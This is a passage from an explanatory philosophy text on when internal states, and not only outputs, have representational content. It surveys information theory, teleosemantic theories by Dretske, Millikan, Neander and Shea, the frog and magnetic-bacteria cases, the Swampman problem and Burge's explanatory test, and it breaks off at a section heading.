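# When an internal process, and not only its output, has representational content

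## Information, content, and the difference between a process and its output

In the philosophy of mind and the cognitive sciences, representational content is what a belief, sentence or picture conveys about its subject. Such things can be accurate or inaccurate because they have content. The belief that today is Tuesday has content, and so does a map of Lisbon. Franz Brentano began the modern discussion in 1874, when he argued that mental phenomena are distinguished by their direction toward an object. Since the arrival of computers, psychologists and neuroscientists have also ascribed content to simpler states, such as firing patterns in the visual cortex that nobody is aware of having, and they explain behaviour by describing how the brain processes these states. Philosophers still disagree about whether these inner states have content of their own or whether only the resulting percepts,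 judgements and spoken sentences do.

When someone enters 27 + 15 on a pocket calculator, its circuits pass through a series of electrical states and the display shows 42. To the user, the display means a number. If the calculator adds column by column, one of the electrical states is the carry. Since 7 and 5 make 12, the circuit puts 2 in the units column and sets a switch that adds 1 to the tens. If the switch sticks and the display shows 32, the display is wrong. Was the state of the switch also wrong, in the way a false sentence is wrong, or did a part merely break?

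*Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing* (Hauser, 1993) makes the awkward argument that a calculator thinks, because it calculates and calculating is thinking. Most people reject the conclusion. One way to resist it is to hold that thoughts have intentionality (they are about something), while the calculator's states have none. But that reply needs an account of what makes a state about something.

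### Vehicles, accuracy and error

A representation has a vehicle and a content. The vehicle is the physical item, such as ink on paper, a voltage, or a pattern of firing neurons. According to Egan's *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, a state has content just in case it represents things to be a certain way, which gives it a condition under which it is accurate. For the belief that it is raining, the accuracy condition is that it is raining. All the causal interaction is between vehicles. Neurons fire because other neurons excite them, and the carry switch adds 1 to the tens because current flows through it, regardless of what either may represent.

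A state misrepresents when its content does not match the world. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives the example of cells in a rat's hippocampus whose firing represents where the rat is. If the firing misrepresents the rat's position, the rat sets off in the wrong direction and misses the food. Misrepresentation can even explain the size of a failure. For example, a man who has the time wrong by fifteen minutes reaches the platform nearly fifteen minutes after his train has left. Shea admits that it is odd for correctness to make a difference to the explanation, because whether the firing is correct depends on where the rat is, and the same firing would have the same immediate effects on the rest of the brain either way. Fred Dretske, in a passage that Egan quotes in *How to Think about Mental Content*, claimed that only a system with "the capacity to get things wrong"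 has something approximating meaning when it gets things right.

Assigning numbers to the calculator's inner states so that the addition comes out right does not settle what those states represent. On Egan's description of an adder, a physical system computes addition if and only if there is a mapping from its physical states to numbers under which the states mapped to n and m cause the state mapped to n + m. If one such mapping works, so does the mapping that assigns every state twice the number, because 2n + 2m = 2(n + m). The causal pattern of adding therefore leaves open which numbers the inner states stand for, and something else has to settle that. The users' habit of reading "42" as forty-two settles it for the display, but not for the carry switch, which nobody reads.

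### Why carrying information is not enough

Perhaps inner states get their content from the information they carry. A state carries information about a condition when the two are statistically dependent, so that learning one changes the probability of the other. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948 as a theory of communication, gives the amount of this dependence as the mutual information:

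I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) · log₂ [ p(x,y) / ( p(x) · p(y) ) ]

The sum runs over every combination of a state x and a condition y. Suppose a detector is either on or off, a condition is present half the time, and the two agree 90 percent of the time, with mismatches equally common in both directions. Then "on and present" and "off and absent" each have probability 0.45, and the two mismatches each have probability 0.05. If the detector and the condition were independent, all four combinations would have probability 0.25. The mutual information is therefore 0.9 · log₂(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 · log₂(0.05/0.25) = 0.763 − 0.232 ≈ 0.53 bits. It would be 1 bit for a perfect detector and 0 bits for a detector whose state was set by a coin toss.

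Mutual information is a real and useful property, but it differs from content in several ways. First, it is symmetrical. Swapping X and Y in the formula gives the same result, so the condition carries 0.53 bits about the detector, just as the detector does about the condition. Representation runs one way, as when a map represents Lisbon without Lisbon representing the map.

A state also carries information about far more things than it represents. Suppose the detector is in an animal's visual system and the condition is a predator overhead, in an unusually dangerous place. The predator affects the detector by casting a shadow on the retina, and the detector might agree with the shadow 98 percent of the time. If the shadow too is there half the time, the detector carries about 0.86 bits about the shadow, against 0.53 about the predator. Shea (2013), in *Naturalising Representational Content*,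 uses a case of this kind to argue that content cannot simply be whatever a state correlates with most strongly. The strongest correlation is usually with a nearby cause, while the more plausible content is often something more distant that matters to the animal. Sometimes the state correlates only weakly with that content, since even a small chance of a predator is worth acting on.

Most importantly, nothing in this measure of information counts as an error. The 10 percent of mismatches are just two of the four terms in the formula. If we rewire the detector so that it is on whenever it used to be off, it disagrees with the condition 90 percent of the time but still carries the same 0.53 bits. We can say that the rewired detector is usually wrong only if we have already decided that "on" means the condition is present, which the statistics do not determine.

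Appealing to causes instead of correlations raises the same difficulty. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, considers a toy theory, which he says no one has ever held, on which a state represents whatever causes it. A red wall in ordinary light and a white wall under a hidden red lamp can cause the same state. On the toy theory, the state then means "a red wall, or a white wall under a red lamp", so it is true in both cases. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the "or" covers every possible cause and the state can never be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* uses measles to show how a natural sign differs from a representation that can be false. If Colleen's spots mean measles in the way smoke means fire, then she has measles, but the sentence "Colleen currently has measles" keeps its meaning even when she is well.

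So a theory of content has to add something to information, such as a function that the state serves, a part of the system that uses the state, or a structure that mirrors the world. Much of the disagreement between theories is about how much to add.

### Four candidates inside a process

The question of whether a process has content can be about its intermediate states, the assumptions stored in the system, the rules by which one state follows another, or the process as a whole. People who seem to disagree are sometimes talking about different things.

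Vision is a richer example than the calculator. Orlandi's *Bayesian Perception Is Ecological Perception* discusses a picture of shaded dots that people typically see as bumps lit from above, although hollows lit from below would send the same pattern of light to the eye. If the picture is turned upside down, the bumps look like hollows. Bayesian models explain this with priors, the probabilities that the visual system assigns to hypotheses before it receives the current evidence. In these models, the system assumes that light comes from above and so favours the hypothesis that the dots are bumps, tests that hypothesis against the input, and produces the percept of a bump.

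Intermediate states are temporary states that occur during each run of a process, such as the carry when adding numbers. In vision they include early responses to jumps in light intensity and, if the Bayesian models are right, the hypothesis that there is a bump while the system is still testing it. Because these states vary with the input, they nearly always carry information about something, so they are probably the easiest candidates to defend as having representational content.

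A stored assumption does not change from one run to the next, and by the formula above, a state that never varies carries zero bits about anything. Ascribing the content "light comes from above" to the visual system therefore requires some ground other than current correlation, and there may well be one. A calculator with a π key stores a constant, and if the third decimal were wrong, every answer about circles would be wrong too. It seems natural to blame those errors on an inaccurate number, even though the number never changes.

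Rules of succession raise a different difficulty, since a system can conform to a rule without containing it, as a falling stone obeys the law of gravity without containing a statement of it. A calculator carries whenever a column adds up to more than nine. It may do so because it is wired that way or because it reads an instruction from memory. The stored instruction would be an obvious vehicle for the rule's content, but with the wiring alone, it is unclear what the vehicle would be.

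Accuracy may not be the right standard for a process as a whole. A written argument consists of sentences that are true or false, but the argument itself is valid or invalid, not true or false. A process could likewise operate entirely on states that have content and have no accuracy condition of its own. When people say that a whole process has content, they usually mean that its steps make sense given what its states represent, as the steps of reasoning do. Orlandi denies this of vision, holding that the percept represents but that everything before it is biased processing over states that do not, so there is no genuine inference. *Literal Perceptual Inference* defends the opposite position. The process lacks conscious awareness, which made the nineteenth-century scientist Hermann von Helmholtz hesitate when he described perception as inference, but awareness may not be essential to inference.

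### How an output can have content that the process lacks

Suppose one calculator adds column by column and another looks up every sum in an enormous table. If both show 42, the display means the same thing on both. Shea uses multiplication to make the general point that there are many ways to get from two written numbers to their product, and that there is a fact about which way a given person or machine does it. A meaningful output is therefore poor evidence that the stages behind it have content, or that the process has any real stages at all.

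The calculator's display can have meaning even if the stages that produce it do not, because its meaning comes from its users. Philosophers call this derived meaning. The percent sign and the red octagon at a road junction also have it, by convention. The internal states of a machine can have derived meaning too. In Moniac, a computer that models the British economy with water, the levels in the tanks stand for national income, taxes and imports. These levels have meaning even in the middle of a run, but they have it because people set up the machine to be read that way, and the water flows only according to physical laws. The calculator's engineers could give the carry switch a meaning in the same way.

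That is little help with brains, because nobody has labelled their states. A neuroscientist can infer a great deal from a firing pattern, but people can also infer a tree's age from its rings, and Martínez observes that nothing in the tree reads them. He argues that a theory of inner content needs to show that the state represents something for the system that contains it, and not merely for the scientist. Researchers who find readable information in a brain must still show that it is in a format the brain can use and that the brain uses it.

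An output can also have content because it is the person's own percept or belief. This content cannot all be derived, because if a word gets its meaning from what speakers think, and their thoughts got theirs from some further interpreter, the explanation would never end. Shea lists four features of beliefs that might matter here: they can be conscious, they can justify other beliefs, people offer them as reasons to one another, and they have a structure like that of sentences. He uses "subpersonal" for representations whose content depends on none of these. Someone who thinks content requires one of them, such as consciousness, can say that the percept of a bump has content but the early response to light intensity that led to it does not. Shea thinks content can arise without any of the four, and he builds his theory up from the subpersonal cases.

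Philosophers disagree even about whether percepts have content. The orthodox view, according to the *Introduction* to *Perception Without Representation*, is that perceptual experiences, like thoughts, have contents that can be evaluated for truth or accuracy.

### Three questions and three answers

Whether a state has content, which content it has, and whether that content explains anything are separate questions. Martínez calls the first two the status question and the content question. When a fly passes, a frog's brain goes into a certain state and the frog's tongue shoots out. The status question is whether that state is a representation at all. If it is, the content question is whether it represents a fly, frog food or a small dark moving thing, and philosophers have proposed all three. The answer affects what counts as an error. A frog that snaps at a pellet is mistaken if the content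 is "fly" and correct if it is "small dark moving thing". Shea declines to separate the status and content questions and wants a single account to answer both.

Even if both questions have answers, the content may explain nothing, because a complete causal account of the vehicles is always available in principle. Shea asks what labels such as "edge" or "fly" add to a wiring diagram that already shows how each input leads to each movement. He answers that they show how the system connects with its surroundings and with the task it performs there, which the wiring alone leaves out. Egan thinks the computational theory already covers those connections, because it includes the regular correlations between inner states and things outside, so the content label is a convenience. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, accepts Egan's strict criteria for what belongs in the theory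 and argues that content meets them in certain studies. Schulte (2023), in *Mental Content*, separates critics who doubt that mental content exists from those who doubt that it explains anything.

The liberal view is that an internal state needs to meet only modest conditions to have content, such as carrying information that the system uses, so many internal states have it. The conservative view is that content requires more than used information, so few states have it. Egan's deflationary view is that the vehicles are real, but that theorists ascribe content to them as a useful gloss on the mechanism, and this gloss does not describe a special relation between the state and the world.

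Artiga (2016) named the liberal view in *Liberal Representationalism* and applied it to activity in the retinal ganglion cells, which carry signals from the eye to the brain. *Challenging Liberal Representationalism* (2019), a reply to Artiga, describes the view as applying to some internal states of plants and bacteria.

"Liberal" and "conservative" also name the sides in a different dispute, about which properties conscious experience presents. *What Can Predictive Processing Tell Us about the Content of Perceptual Experience?* uses the words in this sense. Conservatives hold that only low-level properties, such as colour and shape, enter into the content of experience, and liberals add higher-level ones, such as being a pine tree. Both sides assume that experience has content, and a liberal in this dispute can still be a conservative about whether retinal ganglion cells represent anything.

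## The liberal view that used information is content

Most liberals use the idea of a function, meaning what a part is for, to explain what content requires beyond information. A heart's function is to pump blood, even during a cardiac arrest, when it pumps none. Suppose an inner state's function is to occur when a predator is near. If it occurs when no predator is near, it has failed to perform its function, and that failure counts as an error, which information alone does not allow. Philosophers call theories built on this idea teleosemantic, after the Greek word *telos*, or goal. Martínez credits Ruth Millikan with the first full version, in 1984.

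The functions cannot come from anyone's intentions, because intentions already have content. Most of these theories appeal to history instead. Earlier hearts helped their owners survive and reproduce by pumping blood, which is why hearts exist today, so pumping blood is their function. Hearts also thump, but thumping is not their function because it did not help their owners survive or reproduce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains that things with functions of this kind can malfunction. A damaged pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it.

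New items can have functions too. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) argues that a device can derive its function from the mechanism that produces it, and that some products cannot do what they are for because mechanisms sometimes work under bad conditions. If an octopus shows a skin pattern that no octopus has shown before, the pattern still has the function of hiding the animal on that particular patch of sea bed. Derived functions matter for brains because brains acquire many of their states by learning. Several teleosemantic theories also treat learning as a kind of selection, and training might play the same role for an artificial network.

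### Dretske: indicators that acquire a job

Fred Dretske started from a strict notion of information, which he called indication. A state indicates a condition only if the condition obtains and has probability 1 given the state and certain background conditions. If a fuel gauge is properly wired, a needle at the halfway mark indicates a half-full tank. A detector that agrees with a condition only 90 percent of the time does not indicate that condition by this standard.

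A state cannot indicate something false either, so Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. It can have that function even when it fails to indicate anything.

In his main account, a state gets such a function through learning. Shea gives the example of an animal that learns to reach to the right for a peanut when a light comes on. At first, a state in its brain merely responds to the light, but the light comes on only when there is a peanut on the right, so the state also indicates the peanut. One day the animal happens to reach to the right while the state is active, and it gets the peanut. The reward strengthens the connection between the state and the movement. This would not have happened if the state had not coincided with peanuts, so the state now controls the reaching because of what it indicated. From then on its function is to indicate a peanut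 on the right, so it misrepresents if the experimenter switches on the light without supplying a peanut.

On this view, content also helps explain why the animal is wired as it is. The light and the animal's present wiring are enough to explain why its arm moves now, but the state is wired to that movement partly because it indicated peanuts. Dretske called this a structuring cause, in contrast to whatever triggers the movement on a given day.

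Dretske's account covers less than a liberal would want. Shea points out that it applies only to learning through reward, while people and animals also learn by picking up patterns in what they see and hear. Godfrey-Smith (1992) argued in *Indication and adaptation* that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation and function fails, but he thought the way it fails points toward a better theory. The requirement of a probability of 1 is also hard to meet outside a laboratory.

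### Magnetic bacteria

Dretske looked for the simplest natural case of a mistake and thought he had found it in certain ocean bacteria that cannot live in oxygen-rich water. Tiny magnets inside them, called magnetosomes, line the cell up with the magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the Earth's field slopes down into the ground, so a bacterium that swims toward magnetic north also swims down, toward sediment with little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet above it, it swims up to the surface and dies.

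Whether this is a mistake depends on what the magnetosome has the function of indicating. It has misrepresented if its function is to indicate the direction of oxygen-free water, but it is accurate if its function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. On an intermediate reading, its function is to indicate the Earth's magnetic north. The bar magnet then causes an error, but moving the bacterium to the southern hemisphere does not, even though swimming north there also kills it by taking it up to the surface.

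The bacterium's evolutionary history does not obviously support one reading over the other. Its ancestors found oxygen-free water by following the local field, so selection for one was also selection for the other. Dretske concluded that, on his theory as it stood, this was not a clear case of misrepresentation.

The same problem arises for people, and here we might be less willing than with bacteria to accept that nothing in particular is represented. When someone sees a chair across a room, the light reaching the eye and the firing in the retina carry information about the chair, and the brain has access to the chair only through them. Yet the person sees the chair, not the light or the firing. Explaining why is called the problem of distal content. Dretske's solution was to require that the creature be able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing. If it can keep adding cues without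 limit, there is no fixed list of nearby causes for the state to represent, and only the distant object stays constant. Critics doubt that this solves the problem. The requirement would also seem to rule out error in perceptual systems that are fully in place at birth, which is a serious drawback, and Dretske himself later appears to have dropped it as a general requirement.

### Millikan: content depends on what the consumer needs

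Millikan bases content on what the bacterium needs to survive, rather than on what turns its magnet. On her theory, a producer makes a representation and a consumer responds to it, and selection or learning has shaped the two to work together. The representation's content is the condition that must hold for the consumer to succeed in the normal way.

Animal calls are the clearest example. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) uses the alarm calls of vervet monkeys, which run into trees at one call, look up at another, and look down at a third. These responses make sense if there is a leopard, an eagle, or a snake, respectively, and those are the contents of the calls. The consumer of the call, here the monkey that hears it, only has to react and doesn't have to interpret the call as a person interprets a word.

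To work out a signal's content on this theory, one first finds the consumer and what it is for. One then looks at the past occasions when it did its job and so helped such consumers survive and spread, and asks what condition, specific to that signal, explains why the response worked. Honeybees that return from nectar dance in the hive, and others fly off in a direction and for a distance that depend on the dance. In Shea's example, two seconds of vertical waggling might go with nectar 400 metres away in the direction of the sun. The content is more specific than "there is nectar around somewhere" because different dances lead to different flights, and the presence of nectar somewhere does not explain why this flight, rather than a longer one, led to food.

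Millikan's theory gives the same result for the magnetic bacterium. Following their internal magnets helped its ancestors because it led them to oxygen-free water, and the direction of magnetic north was of no use to them in itself. So on this theory, both the bar magnet and the move to the southern hemisphere cause errors.

"Normal" here refers to the cases that explain why a thing exists, even if they are rare. Very few sperm fertilise an egg, but the ones that do explain why there are sperm. A signal can likewise be wrong most of the time and still have its content. Beavers slap the water with their tails to warn of danger, and other beavers dive. Suppose a dive uses 1 unit of energy and, when there is danger, prevents a loss equivalent to 200 units. Diving is then worthwhile on average as long as the chance of danger is greater than 1 in 200, so a slap could mean danger even if 95 percent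 of slaps were false alarms. On Dretske's definition, such a slap would not indicate danger.

A standard worry is that the consumer also needs many things that the signal does not represent. Without gravity, beavers could not escape by diving, but a tail slap clearly does not represent the strength of gravity. The usual reply is that only conditions specific to the signal count toward its content, and gravity is there whether or not any beaver slaps its tail.

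### What the frog's brain represents

In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Jerome Lettvin and colleagues described the physiology behind the most discussed case. They recorded from single fibres in a frog's optic nerve while moving objects in front of its eye. One type of fibre fired when a small dark object entered its part of the visual field and moved about there. It did not fire when they moved a colour photograph of grass and flowers across the field, either alone or together with a fly-sized object, but it did fire when the object moved against the photograph. They were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers". They noted that a frog will leap at almost anything of the right size that moves like an insect, and will starve among food that stays still.

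These fibres are the outgoing branches of retinal ganglion cells, so they fire early in the process, well before the tongue moves. If their firing has content, then an intermediate state has content, but this leaves open what that content is.

On Millikan's theory, the consumer of the signal is the prey-catching mechanism, and its function is to feed the frog. It could do that only when there was food where the signal indicated, so the content is "frog food there", whether or not the food is a fly.

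Karen Neander's theory gives a different answer because it starts with the producer. A sensory system has what she calls a response function, which is the function of entering a certain state in response to a certain cause. The state then represents that cause. Evolution can select a system only for sensitivities it has. Frogs' eyes respond to size, darkness and movement but have never responded to nutritional value, so frogs' visual systems were not selected for responding to it. The content is "small dark moving thing", or something close to it.

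On its own, this argument would also imply that the state represents the light reflected from the fly, since that light causes the firing too. Neander adds a second condition to rule this out. If a system was selected for responding to both a distant thing and a nearer cause, and it responded to the nearer cause as a means of responding to the distant thing, then the state represents the distant thing. Frogs responded to the light as a means of responding to small dark moving things, not the other way round. Some critics question whether this condition fits with the rest of her theory. Others accept that it does, but think it gives the wrong contents in some cases, perhaps including smell.

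"Fly" has defenders too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Martínez that the state represents the natural kind that explains why being small, dark, moving and nutritious so often go together. Artiga has since combined this with Millikan's theory. The three readings disagree about which snaps of the tongue are mistakes:

| What sets off the state | "Small dark moving thing" | "Frog food" | "Fly" |
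|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | accurate | accurate | accurate |
| An edible beetle | accurate | accurate | error |
| A small dark pellet rolling past | accurate | error | error |
| An experimenter's hand, in a frog with brain damage | error | error | error |

Frogs with damage to the thalamus snap at hands and even at their own limbs, so Neander's reading allows for some error, though less than the other readings do. The frog that starves among motionless flies makes no error on any reading, at least if inactivity in the fibres does not represent the absence of food.

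Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu is an objection to Millikan's theory. The kimu are imaginary animals, all colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. These kimu enjoy the state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to look at the red sunrise. Predators called snorfs happen to hunt in the valleys at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because the climbers avoid them. On Millikan's theory the state means "no snorfs this way", and nothing in a kimu's brain represents red. But if someone plants a red flag in a crowd of snorfs, the kimu with the mutation will run straight to it. It seems odd to say that an animal that has never seen a snorf and would not recognise one is thinking about snorfs. Millikan accepts the result, and asks how else a tortoise could represent something as food, given that nobody can see nutritional value.

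Millikan's contents also threaten to become absurdly detailed. An infected fly does not help a frog, and neither does a healthy fly next to a hungry crow, so perhaps the frog's state means "uninfected food with no crow nearby". She replies that the frog's visual system picks up no information about infections or crows, and so cannot have the function of producing states that match such conditions. This reply is reasonable, but it limits the content by appealing to the system that produces the state, which is close to Neander's starting point.

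Neander also has an argument from vision science. Standard theories of vision hold that the visual system represents an object's surface features before it represents anything deeper that matters for survival. The frog's visual system would not follow that order if its early states represented food and no surface features. However, her requirement that a state's content be among its causes creates difficulties elsewhere. For example, a thought about tomorrow is not caused by tomorrow. She offers the theory only for sensory states, but it may be too strict even for those, since the visual system judges distance partly from cues that correlate with distance but are not caused by it.

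The problem is not limited to frogs. Suppose a new form of haemoglobin spreads among antelopes because it takes up more oxygen, which lets them climb to higher ground, find richer pasture and raise more young. Taking up oxygen, reaching the pasture and raising young all contributed to the trait's selection, so it is hard to say which is its function. The frog's detector likewise spread because it responded to small dark moving things and so helped frogs catch food.

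Some philosophers accept this indeterminacy. Daniel Dennett thinks it is harmless, and Karl Bergman compares it to vagueness, which would explain why philosophers cannot agree about the frog. Egan takes the lack of a single answer as support for her view that theorists choose contents to suit their purposes. A liberal can tolerate the indeterminacy as long as it stays small. On all three readings, the state can be wrong about something in front of the frog, and it is wrong when the experimenter's hand triggers it. It would be much worse if nobody could tell whether the state was about the fly or about the frog's own retina.

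### Shea: explaining success and failure

Artiga applies the producer and consumer model to early vision. The thalamus relays signals from the eye, and parts of it have the function of firing in a certain way when there is a dark spot in one region of the visual field. Later areas have the function of using that activity to find edges. If these are their functions, the thalamus's activity has content even though it is several steps away from any behaviour.

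Shea doubts that brains divide up so neatly. Diagrams of neural circuits show signals going forward, backward and sideways, sometimes skipping stages. Often no single part takes in the representations and produces the behaviour. Artiga treats each stage as the consumer of the one before it, but then success for most stages would mean producing another representation. We may not be able to say what success is for such a stage without already assuming that representations have content.

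His own theory therefore begins with what the whole system achieves. The system must robustly produce some outcome, a history must have stabilised that outcome, and the system must produce it through internal states that stand in useful relations to the world.

An outcome is robust if the system produces it in response to a range of different inputs and under a range of relevant conditions. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes does not meet this requirement, because slightly different temperatures do not count as different inputs. A plant that also closes them when the light changes barely meets it. The magnetic bacterium, which has a single cue, would probably fail. A ball that shakes itself constantly will reach the bottom of a shallow crater from many starting points, but this outcome is not robust because the ball is not responding to anything.

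Stabilisation can come from natural selection, from learning through feedback, or from helping an individual organism stay alive. Shea lists these separately because a simpler definition would be too broad. It would count an outcome as stabilised whenever the outcome helps explain why the thing that produces it is still there. A leaky gas hose may go on leaking because the gas poisons everyone who comes to fix it, but poisoning people is not its function. When an outcome is both robust and stabilised, Shea calls producing it a task function. He also allows task functions that come from design.

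He calls the useful relations exploitable, and they are of at least two kinds. A state can carry information about something, or relations among internal states can mirror relations in the world, as relations among points on a map mirror relations among places. Such a relation gives a state content when it helps explain how the system performs its task function.

One of Shea's cases is reaching for an object. If the target moves mid-reach, the hand changes course and still gets there. This happens even when experimenters move the target during a rapid eye movement, so that the person never notices. A slower process recalibrates the system. When people put on prism goggles that displace everything they see by 15 degrees, they at first miss a target by nearly 15 degrees. With repeated attempts they learn to hit it again, and when they take the goggles off they miss in the opposite direction.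 People with damage to the cerebellum can still correct a reach in mid-course, but they do not adapt to the goggles. Touching the target is therefore robust, and feedback stabilises it.

In a simplified mechanism, one state varies with the direction of the target, another with the direction of the hand, and a third, which drives the arm, with the difference between them. If the target is at 20 degrees and the hand at 5, the third state has the value 15, and the hand moves 15 degrees and reaches the target. It reaches the target because the first two states correspond to where the target and the hand really are. On Shea's conditions, the first two states therefore represent those directions, and the third represents how far the hand has to go.

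With the goggles on, the first state has the value 35 while the target is still at 20. The hand moves 30 degrees instead of 15 and ends up 15 degrees to one side of the target. The second state is accurate, and the first state's error explains the size and direction of the miss. The same miss could have come from an accurate target state and a hand state that was wrong by 15 degrees, in which case a different part of the process would need correcting. The output is the movement of the hand, and looking only at that movement would not tell us which state was wrong.

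Shea argues that talk of representation here is more than a manner of speaking, because the three features tend to occur together for a natural reason. Natural selection and learning favour outcomes that a system can achieve in varying circumstances, and using internal states that correspond to the world is a good way to achieve them. Finding that a system has representations therefore justifies further guesses about it, for example that it can weigh one source of information against another. Critics reply that Shea's conditions are too weak, or that systems that meet them do not differ from systems that fail them in a way that matters for explanation.

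### Too many representations?

These conditions are easy to meet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan's theory arguably implies that all living things have representations, and Shea's seems to imply that many plants and bacteria do. Even *E. coli* may qualify. The bacterium swims in a straight line until it detects a rising concentration of one of several harmful chemicals, then tumbles at random and sets off in a new direction. This takes it away from danger often enough to help keep it alive. Many people would say that something is wrong with a theory that implies *E. coli* has representations.

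Artiga accepts the result. He notes that scientists already speak this way: textbooks on vision describe the activity of the retina as a representation, and students of animal behaviour say the same of states in insects. He admits that this could be loose talk. His main argument is that, under the best available theories of what representations are, these simple states are representations. His standard example is the stickleback, a small fish. In the mating season, males develop red bellies and attack other males. A mechanism in the fish's brain has the function of producing a certain state when there is a red belly in front of the fish, and its motor system has the function of attacking when it receives that state. Because the state sits between a producer and a consumer, it is a representation, probably with a content like "rival male".

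Tyler Burge, whose own theory requires much more, objects that such states are already fully explained by what they respond to and what they are for, so calling them representations adds nothing. Artiga replies that this would follow only if being a representation were something more than having those functions. If water is H2O, a complete explanation in terms of H2O does not show that water played no part. Teleosemantic theories identify being a representation with having the right functions, so Burge is assuming that those theories are false. Artiga's reply works against the objection, but it does not show that the theories are true, and he does not claim that it does. He adds that a concept can be worth having without being the most useful one in every case. Biochemistry, for example, may be a better way to explain a bacterium.

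Other critics look for some feature that real representations have and simple states lack. William Ramsey argues that responding to one thing and triggering another is not enough to make a state a representation. Kim Sterelny proposed that a creature represents a distant thing only if it can detect it through more than one cue. Piping plovers, small shorebirds, take account of a predator's distance and line of approach when they try to distract it from their nest, and Sterelny would say that they represent danger. He would say that Argentine ants, which carry a dead nestmate out of the nest because of the chemicals on its body, represent nothing. When researchers put extracts from dead ants on live pupae, the workers carried 90 percent of the pupae to the refuse pile.

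Artiga answers that the corpse is still what matters to the ants, because getting rid of corpses explains why they have the mechanism. Other species of ants, bees and termites may use oleic acid or touch as the cue for removing their dead, and "they detect dead nestmates" describes what all of them are doing, while a list of chemicals does not. He also argues that Sterelny's test would exclude too much. Some experiments suggest that five-month-old infants have an inborn template for spiders, which responds to a fixed set of features such as curved legs. If relying on a fixed cue disqualifies the ants, it disqualifies the infants too. This second argument seems to me weaker than the first only if one doubts that the template is a representation, as a strict critic might well do.

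The most awkward examples come from outside the senses. Salivary glands produce saliva, which the digestive system consumes and which prepares that system for food. Does saliva represent food? When the blood becomes too concentrated, the brain releases vasopressin, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain water. Does vasopressin represent that the blood is too concentrated? Artiga offers two ways to tighten the conditions for representation. The first requires the connection between signal and response to be arbitrary, meaning that some other signal could have done the same job. Many brain states could have linked red bellies to attacks, but few substances could replace saliva. The second separates signals from contributions. Food helps an animal directly, while a signal helps by prompting it to act at the right time, and the signal is about whatever makes that action succeed.

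Vasopressin passes these tests, and Artiga accepts that it is a representation, since biologists already describe hormones as messages between organs. If the tightened theory still counted some absurd case as a representation, he would weigh that against what the theory gets right. This is a fair way to judge a theory, though it leaves open how much absurdity is too much. A teleosemantic theory can also be less liberal. Schulte, for example, keeps the appeal to functions but requires that the producer be able to track one feature through changing stimulation, which excludes bacteria and probably sticklebacks' simpler reflexes.

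### Swampman and the need for a history

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroys him in a swamp and that, by chance, a molecule-for-molecule copy of him forms from the surrounding matter. The copy walks home, greets Davidson's friends and continues writing philosophy papers. On a theory that bases content on function and function on history, none of the copy's parts has a function, so none of his states has content. He has no beliefs about his friends and does not even see them. Most people find this hard to accept, given that nobody could tell the copy from Davidson. It is even harder to accept if the copy is conscious. If he has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that something red is there, so his sensation seems to have content.

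Some defenders of the view that content depends on history try to explain away the intuition that Swampman has thoughts. They argue that everything in nature that looks as well designed as an eye has a history of selection, so we wrongly assume that Swampman's eyes are for seeing, and we make the same mistake about his thoughts. Millikan and Neander also compare content with water. In 1700 it was natural to think that water could turn out to be something other than H2O, but this was false. Content may also have a hidden nature, which may lie in its history.

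David Papineau argues that his theory is about what content is in the actual world, so an imaginary man is no more relevant to it than an imaginary liquid is to chemistry. He concedes that real cases would be a threat, and Peters (2014) claims to have found some in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*. Some creature was the first to have a representation. Suppose a mutation gave it a new inner state that occurred in the presence of some danger and made it flee, and it survived and passed the state on. On Papineau's theory, the state has content in the offspring because it has a history of selection there, if only one generation long. In the first creature it has neither, although parent and offspring respond to the danger in exactly the same way. Gradual evolution does not remove the problem, because it still requires a step, however small, from no content to content.

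Shea replies to the Swampman case that content explains how a system succeeds in its environment. When Swampman first appears, he has not succeeded or failed at anything, and it is unclear what would count as success for him. So his states have no content, and our explanation of him is complete without it. Shea thinks this reply does not save the older theories, because they require a long evolutionary history, which is more than the explanation needs. As soon as Swampman starts to eat, learn and stay out of danger, some of his behaviour has helped him survive, and his states can begin to have content.

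The same reply partly answers Peters's case. On Shea's account, the new state can have content in the first creature's own lifetime, not only in its offspring, because once the state has helped the creature escape, fleeing has contributed to its survival. The first escape remains a difficulty. The creature fled because its inner state matched the danger, which looks like the kind of success that content should explain, but at that moment the state had no history that could give it content.

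Bence Nanay avoids the difficulty by defining functions without reference to history. On his view, a part has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness, even if no similar part has ever done so before. Swampman and the first creature to flee would therefore both have content from the start. This account of functions has drawn heavy criticism. Gualtiero Piccinini's alternative ties functions to regular contributions to goals such as survival and reproduction. It depends much less on the past, but what counts as regular may still depend partly on what earlier members of the population did.

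## Burge's view that content must be needed for explanation

Tyler Burge objected that calling a stickleback's inner states representations adds nothing to our explanation of its attacks. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), a book about the simplest minds that can represent the physical world, he explains when he thinks the word does add something. His test, as Gross describes it in *Perception and the Origins of Temporal Representation*, is that we may ascribe content to a state only if the best explanation needs it. The explanation has to rely on the fact that the state can be accurate or inaccurate. Burge thinks that vision science passes this test and that most of the liberals' simple examples fail it.

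Almost anything would pass a weaker test, because we can describe almost anything as if it had accuracy conditions. Burge's lecture *Origins of Perception* (2010), translated by Barcellos (2026) as *Tradução do original “Origins of Perception”*, gives two examples. We could treat an organism's DNA as a more or less accurate representation of its body, or a planet's position in its orbit as a representation of its normal path around the sun. Neither description helps geneticists or astronomers explain anything. Burge wants to pick out states for which being accurate or inaccurate is part of what kind of state they are, regardless of who describes them.

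### Sensory registration and biological function

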